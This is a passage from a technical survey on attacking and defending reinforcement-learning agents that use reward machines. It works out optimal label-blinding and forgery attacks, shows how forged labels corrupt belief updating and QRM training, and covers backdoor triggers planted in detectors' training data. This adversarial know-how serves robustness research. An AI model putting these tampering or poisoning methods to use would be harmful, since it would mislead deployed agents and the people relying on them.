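These attacks follow simple rules, so they don't show the most damage an attacker could do. Nodari considers the strongest attack practically impossible to compute, because loops in a reward machine create infinitely many paths and simulating even a large finite number would take too long.

*Dynamic programming*, however, can find the best plan despite loops, because it gives a value to each situation instead of examining each path. Nodari's own training method uses it to compute the shaping rewards. The method treats every possible label as an action that moves the reward machine, then repeatedly updates the value of each machine state until the values settle. This works whether or not the machine has loops.

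The Simple Cookie World, where the agent can press the button over and over, provides a short example. Suppose the attacker gains 1 point if the agent fails and pays c points for every label it alters. The agent first presses the button at step 4 of a 500-step episode, and once the machine registers the press, the agent needs six more steps to eat the cookie. Let Wₖ be the most that the attacker can expect to gain when the agent has just pressed the button and k labels remain, including the one for this press. If k is 6 or less, the agent has too little time left, so the attacker can let the label through and Wₖ = 1. Otherwise

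Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ − c).

The attacker either lets the label through and gains nothing, or hides it, loses c points and faces the same choice one step later. At step 4, 497 labels remain. The attacker can ignore the last six presses, which an attacker who hides all instances would hide needlessly, so the attack is worth 1 − 491c as long as this is positive. With c = 0.001, the attacker gains 0.509 points by hiding 491 presses, while a hallucination attack that forges {B} at the first step changes only one label and gains 0.999 points. If c is above 1/491, or about 0.002, the best blinding attack is to do nothing.

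The same method works for a complete grid world. Let s be the true state of the world and u the machine state. The agent takes the action a that its policy chooses, the world moves to s′, and the labelling function produces the true label σ. The attacker then chooses which label σ̃ to send:

Wₖ(s, u) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) max [ Wₖ₋₁(s′, δᵤ(u, σ̃)) − cost(σ, σ̃) ].

The cost is c if σ̃ differs from σ and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over all subsets of σ for a blinding attack and over all possible labels for a hallucination attack. W is 0 once the agent has completed its task, and 1 if time runs out first. This is the attacker's decision process described earlier for observation attacks, with the machine state added as the agent's memory.

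An ordinary computer can easily do this calculation for Cookie World. On a map of 100 squares, with three possibilities for the cookie (absent, in room 0 or in room 2) and four machine states before the task ends, there are 1,200 combinations. Over 500 steps, the attacker has to compute 600,000 values, each from a few possible moves and a limited set of labels. If the policy also reads the labels directly, each combination must include the last label sent, which makes the table larger but does not change the method.

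The main difficulty is that the attacker has to know the victim's policy, the reward machine, the labelling function and the probabilities that govern the world. It also needs the true state at every step, including facts the agent can't see, such as which room holds the cookie. An attacker who sees only the labels would have to plan with probabilities for the hidden facts, which is much harder. In a large world the table would also become too big, so the attacker would have to approximate it, for example by training a neural network, as Zhang and colleagues did for observation attacks.

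Nodari wanted an attack that needs little knowledge, so simple rules were a reasonable choice. But a developer testing an agent usually has everything the exact calculation requires. In small worlds like these, that calculation would give the highest failure rate any label attack could cause, and varying c would show how that rate depends on the number of altered labels.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a calculation or any later experiment with deliberate attacks on a labelling function. Nodari proposed white-box attacks and planned hallucination attacks as future work, but in the follow-up research Nodari and Cerutti tested only random noise, which they suggest can stand in for both sensor failures and hostile interference. Parac and colleagues, including Nodari and Cerutti, have since worked on agents that learn and use reward machines when the event detector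 is unreliable.

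## Agents that treat labels as uncertain

Nodari's agents treat every label as correct. Several other methods assume that the event detector makes mistakes. Li and colleagues formulated this problem in 2022, and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to harder tasks. In both papers, the agent receives correct rewards during training, but its policy never has access to the true labels and must act on the history of observations and actions and the output of an imperfect detector.

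### Three ways to estimate the machine state

Both papers use the example of a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Its reward machine stays in u₀ until the robot has gold and then moves to u₁. The robot can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. For each square, it has only a probability that digging there yields gold.

With *thresholding*, the agent treats the most probable label as true and moves the machine accordingly. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability of gold to a square that actually holds pyrite. If it digs there, the machine moves to u₁ and the robot leaves for the depot with pyrite. The machine state doesn't record the 40% probability that the square wasn't gold, and every later step starts from the wrong state.

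With *independent belief updating*, the agent keeps a probability bₜ(u) for every machine state u and updates all of them at each step:

bₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ bₜ(u) Pr(σ).

Here Pr(σ) is the detector's probability for the label σ, and the sum covers every pair of u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. The policy takes the whole list of probabilities as input instead of a single machine state.

With *temporal dependency modelling*, a recurrent neural network takes the history of observations and actions and outputs the probability of each machine state, without producing any labels. To train this network, the developer needs recorded episodes with the true machine state marked at every step.

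### One update, and the same reading again

Parac and colleagues work through a belief update in their 2026 paper. An office robot has to fetch coffee and take it to the office. Two of the 108 squares on its map have a coffee machine, and its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visits all squares equally often, 10,800 visits include 200 to a coffee machine, of which the sensor detects 198. The other 10,600 visits produce 106 false detections. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is therefore only

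198 / (198 + 106) ≈ 0.65.

The robot starts without coffee, so b(u₀) is almost 1. After one detection,

b(u₀) ≈ 1 × 0.35 = 0.35 and b(u₁) ≈ 1 × 0.65 = 0.65.

Suppose the robot then pushes against a wall, stays on the same square and gets the same reading. The update multiplies b(u₀) by 0.35 again, which leaves 0.12 and raises b(u₁) to 0.88. A third reading raises it to 0.96. The belief keeps rising because the formula treats each reading as another chance to have found coffee, even though the robot hasn't moved.

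The correct belief depends on what causes the sensor's errors. If something on that square always looks like a coffee machine, the sensor will repeat its mistake, so further readings add no information. If the errors are random each time, a second detection is strong evidence. The last two columns below follow from Bayes' rule and are not in the paper.

| Readings on one square | Independent updating | Correct if errors repeat | Correct if errors are random each time |
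|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| coffee, coffee | 88% | 65% | 99.5% |
| coffee, coffee, coffee | 96% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| coffee, nothing | 65% | cannot happen | 1.9% |

Independent updating gives the wrong answer in both cases. The last row matters most for security. If errors are random, the second reading should almost cancel the first, but the machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀, so b(u₁) can't fall.

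Li and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this. In some partially observable tasks, independent updating can't reach the correct belief even with an ideal detector, because later evidence can't undo an earlier transition. Thresholding can't reach it either, because it can't represent uncertainty. Temporal dependency modelling can always reach it if its network is ideal.

### What agents learned to do with false confidence

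False confidence affects what agents learn as well as what they estimate. In the Kitchen task, a robot must make sure three chores are done, but it can't see the kitchen from the foyer. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. With independent updating, the robot treats every step in the foyer as another one-in-three chance that the chore is done. After ten steps, its belief that the dishes are clean is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, when it should still be 33%. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments, these agents often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen. In the mining task, agents with independent updating repeatedly dug in the same square.

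Thresholding failed in a different way. In the Traffic Light task, an agent has to drive through an intersection to collect a package and then return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera only faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. Thresholding then picks the more likely answer, which is that the light was not red. Agents with thresholding often learned to reverse through red lights.

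The 2024 paper also includes a simulated robot car that must touch a pillar of a named colour. For each of the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, using equivalent data for every method. Over eight runs, temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true labels in every task. Thresholding and independent updating did well in some tasks and badly in others. Agents with a recurrent network but no reward machine made little progress.

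These results favour predicting the machine state from the whole history, but the network that does this works only for the reward machine it was trained on. Li and colleagues also warn that it may be inaccurate if some transitions are rare in the training data. Thresholding and independent updating can instead use a general detector. In the Traffic Light task, GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, needed no extra training and was nearly as effective as a purpose-built detector.

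### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

So far the designer has supplied the reward machine. In 2024, Parac and colleagues introduced Prob-IRM, a method that learns the machine and the policy together from noisy labels. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays an episode and uses its sensor readings to calculate a probability for each event at each step.
2. The program draws several definite versions of the episode, making each event present or absent according to its probability.
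3. It marks each version with the episode's true ending, which is success, permanent failure or unfinished.
4. ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, looks for the reward machine with the lowest total cost. The cost is the length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each example the machine gets wrong.
5. The agent trains with this machine and tracks its state by independent updating. If its beliefs about how episodes ended differ too much from the true endings, ILASP learns a new machine and the agent starts training again.

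Suppose a successful episode contains one possible coffee event and one possible office event, each with a probability of 90%. About 81% of the sampled versions contain both events, 9% only coffee, 9% only the office and 1% neither. The program merges identical versions and adds up their penalties. A machine that requires coffee and then the office fits the most common version, and ignoring the others may be penalized less than adding rules for them.

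The original version of Prob-IRM stored its value estimates in tables and rounded the beliefs to keep the tables small. Parac and colleagues tested it on three tasks in an office grid world: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail in either order, and visiting locations A, B, C and D in sequence. They adjusted the sensors so that detections were correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. When only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, agents often did as well as those with a handcrafted machine, but not in the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task or the two noisiest versions of the four-location task. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, runs at the 50% setting did not finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical setting was about 75%.

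### The larger test in 2026

In 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the tables with a neural network trained by PPO, so the method no longer needs rounded beliefs and can handle continuous environments. They kept the three office tasks, with five sets of ten random maps each, and added three tasks in Water World, where the agent moves among twelve drifting balls and has to touch balls of certain colours in order. They ran each Water World task with five random starting arrangements.

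The noise model assumes that each event's probability depends only on its own sensor, that the sensor's error rates are fixed, and that the agent knows for certain whether and how an episode has ended. In the main experiments, only the first required event was noisy, except in the task that requires coffee and mail in either order, where both were noisy. Parac and colleagues set the sensor confidence (the probability that a detection is correct) to 100%, 90% or 80%.

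They compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. *Perfect RM* uses a handcrafted reward machine and also tracks beliefs. *ISA* learns a machine but treats every sensor reading as true. *Recurrent PPO* uses a recurrent network instead of a machine. The paper presents its main results as learning curves, and the following comparison is based on them.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
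| Coffee | matches Perfect RM | solves it only without noise | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail | comparable to Perfect RM | solves it only without noise | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 100% and 90%, weaker at 80% | solves it only without noise | fails |
| Red, green, blue | close to Perfect RM | much worse with noise | learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | matches Perfect RM | worse with noise | succeeds, but learns more slowly |
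| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at all levels | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

The weaker result at 80% on the four-location task came from one particularly difficult set of maps. ISA failed without noise on the last task mainly because of the new training set-up, not the labels. The set-up gave its learner many conflicting examples at once, and the learner ran out of time.

In further tests with 80% confidence on all sensors, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. A longer task gives the sensors more chances to make an error, so fewer successful episodes provide a clean example. Learning the machine also took more computing time when the sensors were noisy. In the four-location task, ILASP used an average of 0.2% of the training time without noise and 27% at 80% confidence, with a maximum of 75%.

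When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. Each step adds a little to the estimated probability that the robot has picked up coffee and reached the office, and the program ends an episode when the estimated probability that the task is over reaches 50%. With the handcrafted machine, this probability built up quickly enough to end some episodes too early. It built up more slowly with the learned machine.

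These results are much more informative about false detections than about missed ones. In the earlier coffee example, coffee is so rare that a sensor must be correct about 99.5% of the time to reach 80% confidence. One in five of its detections is then false, but it misses only about one real event in 200. By contrast, Nodari's random blinding altered up to half of all labels.

In one additional test, which included more missed events, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The learned machine did only slightly worse than the handcrafted one, but neither led to an optimal policy.

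The thresholding results also suggest that the noise was fairly mild. In the coffee task with 80% confidence on all sensors, a 90% threshold rejected every detection and made learning impossible. With a 70% threshold, every detection was accepted, including the false ones, and the agents still performed well. ISA also accepts every detection, but it has to find a machine that fits every example. Much of its difficulty may therefore come from learning a machine from contradictory examples rather than from acting on an occasional wrong label.

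### Reward machines that read observations directly

In Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines, transitions have conditions on the raw state instead of event labels, so Nodari's attacker has no labels to intercept. But the machine still depends on the state values it reads.

Suppose a delivery robot's machine moves to its next state when the position reading x exceeds 9.5. If the true reading is 9.4 and an attacker raises it by 0.2, the machine receives 9.6 and records an arrival that hasn't happened. If the true reading is 9.6, the attacker can hide a real arrival by lowering the reading to 9.4. The machine stays in the wrong state even if the attacker stops immediately.

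The condition gives some protection against small changes to the reading. At x = 4, a shift of 0.2 can't trigger the transition, whereas an attacker who controls the labels can report an arrival from anywhere. A designer can calculate this safety margin directly from the formula, which is much harder with a neural detector. The margin gives no protection against an attacker who can replace the reading with any value.

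As with a shared camera image, an attacker who alters the position reading at its source gives false data to both the policy and the machine, so comparing the two won't expose the attack. If the policy and the machine receive the position separately, falsifying only the machine's copy would have much the same effect as a label attack.

Conditions like x > 9.5 suit coordinates and joint angles, but it would be impractical to write one that detects "there is a cookie in this room" from thousands of pixels. A designer could use a vision model to extract object positions from the image and apply the conditions to those. But that model would do much the same job as a labelling function, and an attacker could intercept its output.

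### From random errors to chosen ones

The experiments by Li, Parac and their colleagues cover noisy sensors, imperfect detectors and hidden information, but not deliberate tampering. The agents' response to Nodari's attacks is therefore unknown, though their update rules allow some predictions.

If the button sensor in the Simple Cookie World is right 90% of the time and the button is pressed on one step in ten, as in the undisturbed example, a detection has a 50% chance of being a real press. An attacker who forges one detection raises the belief b(u₁) from 0 to 50%, a second raises it to 75%, and a third to about 88%. The first forgery alone would mislead an agent that trusts labels. Belief updating therefore forces the attacker to forge more labels, but three labels are still only 0.6% of a 500-step episode, and later readings can't lower the belief.

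A more accurate sensor makes forgery more effective, because the agent has good reason to trust it under normal conditions. If the sensor is right 99% of the time, one forged detection raises b(u₁) to 92%.

When an attack hides every button press, each "no press" reading from the 90% sensor still leaves a 1.2% chance that a press occurred. These chances add up, and b(u₁) passes 50% after 57 such readings. The agent might then leave the button and find the cookie. This recovery would be accidental, because the agent's belief would have risen just as much if it had spent those steps in the hallway without pressing anything. With the 99% sensor, the same rise takes about 618 readings, so the episode would end first.

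An attacker can also exploit Prob-IRM's rule for ending episodes. In the coffee task with 80% confidence on both sensors, a forged coffee detection followed by a forged office detection raises the belief in success to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is above the 50% limit, so the episode ends with no coffee delivered. During training, the agent would also receive 0.64 of the full reward, because Parac and colleagues calculate rewards from changes in belief. The true ending of the episode would reveal the error, and enough such errors would trigger relearning, but only if the attacker can't falsify the ending.

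All these figures assume that the attacker can change only the sensor's yes-or-no reading and that the agent calculates the probabilities itself. The agent is less secure if the detector calculates them instead, because an attacker can then replace them with 0 or 1. A single forged button press would make the agent certain of u₁, and a hidden press would leave it with no doubt that could build up.

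Temporal dependency modelling offers the strongest protection against an attacker who can alter only labels. If its network takes only observations and actions as input, the attacker has no labels to change. In Nodari's worlds, the labels depend on what the agent sees and does, so the history contains the information needed to infer them. But Li and colleagues also allow a version that combines the outputs of another detector, and an attacker could still alter those outputs. Both versions are open to attacks on the observations.

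Ignoring labels also reduces an agent's reward if they contain information that the agent can't observe. Li and colleagues prove this with a world that has two hidden states, each with a different correct action. The label reveals the state, so an agent that receives it can earn a reward at every step. Without the label, the agent can only guess and is right half the time.

A known error rate could also help an agent to detect tampering. If a sensor misses one press in 100 and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. An agent that stands at the button, presses it ten times and gets no detection has overwhelming evidence that its noise model is wrong, though a broken sensor would produce the same evidence as an attacker. Independent updating can't use this evidence because it takes the detector's probabilities, and the error rate behind them, as given.

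## How label attacks differ from attacks on raw observations

Altering a camera image and altering an event label both give the agent false information about an unchanged world. But the two attacks require different kinds of access and different ways of searching for effective changes, and a single false label can do harm for much longer than a single false image. The attacks overlap when a vision model computes the labels, because an attacker can then falsify a label by altering the image.

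### What changes, and how the attacker finds it

An attacker can change a sensor reading by a small amount. The braking robot described earlier changed its action only when the attacker could shift each reading by more than 0.02. The smallest possible change to a label, however, is one whole event, and its effect depends on the machine state. In the Simple Cookie World, a forged {B} moves the machine out of u₀ but does nothing in u₁.

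One of the better defences against attacks on observations is to penalise the agent for large changes in output after small changes in input. This defence doesn't work for labels, because a reward machine is meant to let the agent act differently on the same observation, such as going right in state u₀ and left in state u₁. An agent that acted the same way in both states would be immune to false labels, but it would never finish its task.

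Attackers also search for the two kinds of attack differently. A neural network has a gradient, which an attacker can use to improve a perturbation of the raw observation step by step. Labels have no gradient, but in a small task like Cookie World a program can check every false label. It is harder to choose when to tamper with a label and to predict what the agent will do in the wrong machine state.

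Label attacks can also require less knowledge of the agent. Gradient attacks on observations need the victim's network or a substitute, while a simple blinding attack on labels needs no model of the agent. However, the label attacker must be able to read and rewrite messages inside the system, whereas some observation attacks work from outside with a laser or a mirror. Label attacks are therefore harder than their knowledge requirements alone suggest.

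### How long one false input lasts

In the Simple Cookie World, an undisturbed agent presses the button at step 4 and eats the cookie at step 10. Its policy depends only on the current image and the machine state. If the attacker replaces one image after the first move with the view from the button's square, the agent tries to press the button at step 2, before reaching it.

If the labelling function receives the true image, it reports no button press. The machine stays in u₀, the next image is true, and the agent continues to the right after losing one step.

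Now suppose the labelling function reads the same false image and reports B if the agent was at the button and its action was a press. Both conditions appear to hold, so the function outputs {B} and the machine moves to u₁. The agent goes left to an empty room and stays there, although every later image and label is correct. Forging the label directly has the same result.

| What the attacker falsifies, once | Label received | Machine state | Result |
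|---|---|---|---|
| the policy's image only | {} | stays in u₀ | cookie eaten at step 11 |
| the label only | {B} | u₀ → u₁ | failure |
| the image that both programs read | {B} | u₀ → u₁ | failure |

This example follows from the rules of the task and the machine, and Nodari did not test it.

More generally, suppose the machine state is wrong and each step has probability q of producing an event that corrects it. The state then stays wrong for 1/q steps on average. If the attacker hides one button press, q is close to 1 because the agent presses again, whereas a forged press makes the agent walk away from the button, so q is close to 0. The most harmful false labels therefore lead the agent away from the event that would correct the machine state.

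Other forms of memory can also make a false observation last. An agent that acts on its last four images uses a false one in four decisions. A recurrent network carries a summary of the past, hₜ, from step to step. In a very simple version,

hₜ₊₁ = λhₜ + oₜ,

shifting one observation by δ still shifts the summary by λᵏδ after k further steps. With λ = 0.9, about 35% of the shift remains after ten steps and 0.5% after 50. A wrong machine state doesn't fade like this. But practical recurrent networks can learn to hold a value until something changes it, so a false image could affect them for as long as a false label affects a reward machine. The air-hockey robot described earlier relied on its memory, but that experiment didn't test how long false information would persist.

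One wrong action can do lasting damage even if the agent has no memory. If the braking robot drives on at a crossing, braking at the next step may be too late. In Symbol World, collecting one wrong symbol ends the episode. But an agent without memory sees its new situation correctly after the wrong action and can choose the best action still available, whereas an agent that has received a false label can keep choosing wrong actions even if nothing harmful has happened yet.

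### Detecting and repairing the damage

An agent whose labels are false may still have true observations to check them against. In Cookie World, it might see a cookie while its machine state indicates that the cookie is in another room. The agent could also run a second copy of the labelling function on its own computer to detect any label that an attacker changed on the way from a labelling server. But that computer might not be able to run a large vision model, which is one reason to use a server. The second copy also would not help if the attacker altered the image before either copy processed it.

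An alarm is also less useful after a label attack, because a reward machine in the wrong state must still be corrected. A policy without memory has no internal error to repair once it receives true observations again. To correct the reward machine, the agent could store its observations and actions, recompute all the labels with a trusted detector and rerun the machine from the start. This takes at most 500 detector calls in a 500-step episode, but it works only if the stored observations are true.

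No common scale measures how conspicuous the two attacks are. Perturbation size, the usual measure for images, has no meaning for labels. The tampering rate can be computed for both, but it is 0.2% for an attacker who forges one label in 500 and 100% for one who shifts every image slightly.

### When an altered image changes a label

Suppose a vision model in Cookie World checks each image for a cookie. The agent has pressed the button and enters room 2, where the cookie is. The attacker alters this one image just enough to make the model miss the cookie, so the machine receives {2} and records the wrong room, as in the earlier blinding example. As in a label attack, the attacker chooses which event to change and when, but uses a gradient to alter the image instead of intercepting a label.

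Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, analysed this weakness in image classifiers. In their model, a neural network recognises attributes, such as the colour and shape of a road sign, and a separate probabilistic model computes the class from them. Assuming that the attributes are independent given the image, they prove that

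change in class probabilities ≤ change in attribute probabilities ≤ sum of the changes for each attribute.

Each change is a total variation distance under the worst permitted perturbation, averaged over images. The second stage can't make the error larger, because it applies the same rule to the true and the false attributes. The theorem doesn't imply that it will make the error smaller.

The same argument applies to a single step of a reward machine, but errors can accumulate over many steps. If an attacker gives the detector an independent 1% chance of a false label at each step, a 36-step episode has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.99³⁶) of containing at least one. Most random label errors did no harm in Nodari's tests, but an attacker who alters images can wait until a false label would do harm.

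Chen and Zhao also propose a defence. Suppose that an attack makes the network describe a red, round no-entry sign with a slash as blue. If no common sign has that combination of attributes, the model can treat it as the nearest one that exists. When the common combinations for different classes always differ in at least d attributes, this method can tolerate

⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

false attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. In their tests on image classifiers, it gave better protection than existing models of the same kind against three types of attack.

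The formula also shows that the method can't tolerate any errors in Cookie World's labels, because {2} and {2, c} differ in only one event. Adding the event suggested earlier, for "this room contains no cookie", would raise the difference to two. A single false event would then produce an impossible label, which the agent could reject but not correct. Correction requires a difference of at least three events, and their detectors must not all fail on the same altered image. Even then, the method would not stop an attacker who can rewrite the whole label.

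### Experiments on learned symbols

The most relevant experiments test a neural detector combined with fixed symbolic rules, though not in a reinforcement-learning agent. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) attacked two kinds of classifier in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. One was an ordinary neural network. The other used a network to detect symbols and a logic program to compute the answer from them. The attacker had full access to both and made small changes to images or sound recordings. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that each classifier lost, with a range where the researchers tried several settings of the logic program.

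| Task | Ordinary network | Network and logic program |
|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s among five digits | 31% | 7–9% |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identifying leaves | 60% | 68–79% |
| Recognising single spoken words | 66% | 81–87% |
| Judging dots and paths (Pathfinder) | 71% | 97–99% |

Without an attack, the two kinds of classifier were within seven percentage points of each other on every task. The logic program clearly helped with counting but not with object recognition, and the classifiers that used it lost more accuracy on the last three tasks.

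In Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues inspected the symbols and found that they didn't correspond to the dots and paths in the picture. The network had learned to switch a single symbolic dot on or off in the same place in every image, which was enough to produce the right answer. A correct answer from wrong symbols is usually called a *reasoning shortcut*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The car would still stop if its detector confused the two.

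A labelling function that learns only from rewards might develop the same fault. If a later task required the car to wait for a pedestrian to cross and then for the light to turn green, the confusion would put the reward machine in the wrong state even without an attack. The Pathfinder result also raises the possibility that such symbols are easier to attack, but one task can't show that the shortcut caused the vulnerability.

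### What symbolic rules block and what they pass on

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who tamper with a detector's training data. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and changes their answers. The trained model works normally except on images that contain the trigger. In this study, the attacker altered 10% of the training examples. The study compared an ordinary network with DeepProbLog, which passes a network's output to a fixed logic program.

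In one task, the system multiplies a handwritten digit by a second number that the attacker can't change. An attacker who wants the answer 13 can't get it from the logic program, because no two digits have the product 13. An attacker who wants the answer 0 only has to make the network read the digit as 0. Corallo and colleagues call the best success rate that the rules allow the target's *reachability*,

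R(y) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = y],

where y is the attacker's target, z is the symbol that the trigger produces, c is the trusted information and K is the logic program. For the answer 24, the best choice of digit works with only one of the ten possible second numbers, so R is about 10%.

The other two tasks in the table are choosing an item of clothing to go with a given one, and choosing driving actions from a traffic scene. These results are for a patch trigger.

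| Task and target | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing, bag | 99.9% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Driving, forward | 97.9% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Driving, forward and stop | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The bag result is slightly above its limit, probably because the limit depends on which test examples the researchers count. The rules completely blocked impossible answers, but the network had still learned the trigger. When the attacker accepted any wrong answer, the patch succeeded against DeepProbLog 92.6% of the time on an addition task and 95.7% on driving, compared with 98.4% and 94.6% against the ordinary network. On addition, a trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded 86.4% of the time against DeepProbLog and 55.6% against the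 ordinary network.

A reward machine's transitions limit an attacker in a similar way. In the Simple Cookie World, no single label can take the machine from u₀ to the finished state u₂. But an attacker who only wants the agent to fail can move the machine to u₁ instead with one false {B}. Making the agent fail is the more common goal in research on label attacks, and the logic program helped least against it.

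The comparison with DeepProbLog does not hold over several steps. Every example in the multiplication task comes with a new trusted number, but the corresponding information in a reward machine is its current state, which is trustworthy only until the first successful attack. For example, a false {B} followed by a false {C} takes the machine from u₀ to u₂. Rules that block an attack's target at one step may therefore only delay the attack, a possibility that the experiments with single images did not test.

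### False labels during training

During training, a false label corrupts the reward as well as the machine state. If the designer uses reward shaping, a false transition can also earn the agent a bonus for progress it has not made.

If an attacker falsifies an observation but the labels remain correct, the agent records a true reward under the wrong observation, whereas a false label makes it record a false result for something it observed correctly. QRM spreads either error because it updates the value functions of all machine states after every step.

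Suppose an agent in Symbol World collects the symbol a in the north room, and an attacker changes the event A to B. The reward changes from +1 to −1 for the two of the nine instructions that allow a from the north room, and from −1 to +1 for the two that allow b from there. QRM computes a reward for every instruction, so one false label reverses four rewards, whichever instruction the agent was following.

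Some of this damage is invisible when it happens. Suppose the agent in the Simple Cookie World steps right from its starting square while the machine is in u₀, and the attacker forges {C}, the event for eating the cookie. No transition from u₀ depends on C, so the machine stays in u₀ and returns the usual reward of −0.1. But QRM also calculates what would have happened in u₁, where {C} ends the task with a reward of +1. It therefore raises the value of stepping right from this square in u₁.

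In u₁ the cookie is three squares to the left of the start. With γ = 1, the correct values at the starting square are 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right. With a learning rate of 0.1, k forged labels in a row raise the second value to

1 − 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ,

which exceeds 0.8 when k = 7. On its way back from the button, an agent with these values would turn round at the starting square, turn round again one square later, and continue like this until time ran out. All seven forgeries could occur while the machine was in u₀, without changing its state or the reward the agent received.

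Correct labels reverse the damage, because QRM moves the value back towards 0.6 each time the agent makes the same move with a true label. To keep the average above 0.8, the attacker must forge more than half of the labels for this move or attack just before training ends. A forged label may have a longer effect on agents that use neural networks. These agents usually store past steps in a *replay memory* and sample from it at random for later updates, so they may learn from the same false result many times.

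These effects follow from QRM's update rule, and their size in practice is unknown. Nodari attacked only agents that had already been trained, and Erdelez's experiments with noisy training labels used random errors.

The backdoor experiments suggest that an attacker could also corrupt labels by poisoning the detector's training data, without touching the agent's. In the multiplication task, the DeepProbLog models with a patch backdoor still gave the right answer on almost 99% of ordinary images, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. A button detector with such a backdoor could report a press whenever the camera saw a certain sticker on the hallway wall.
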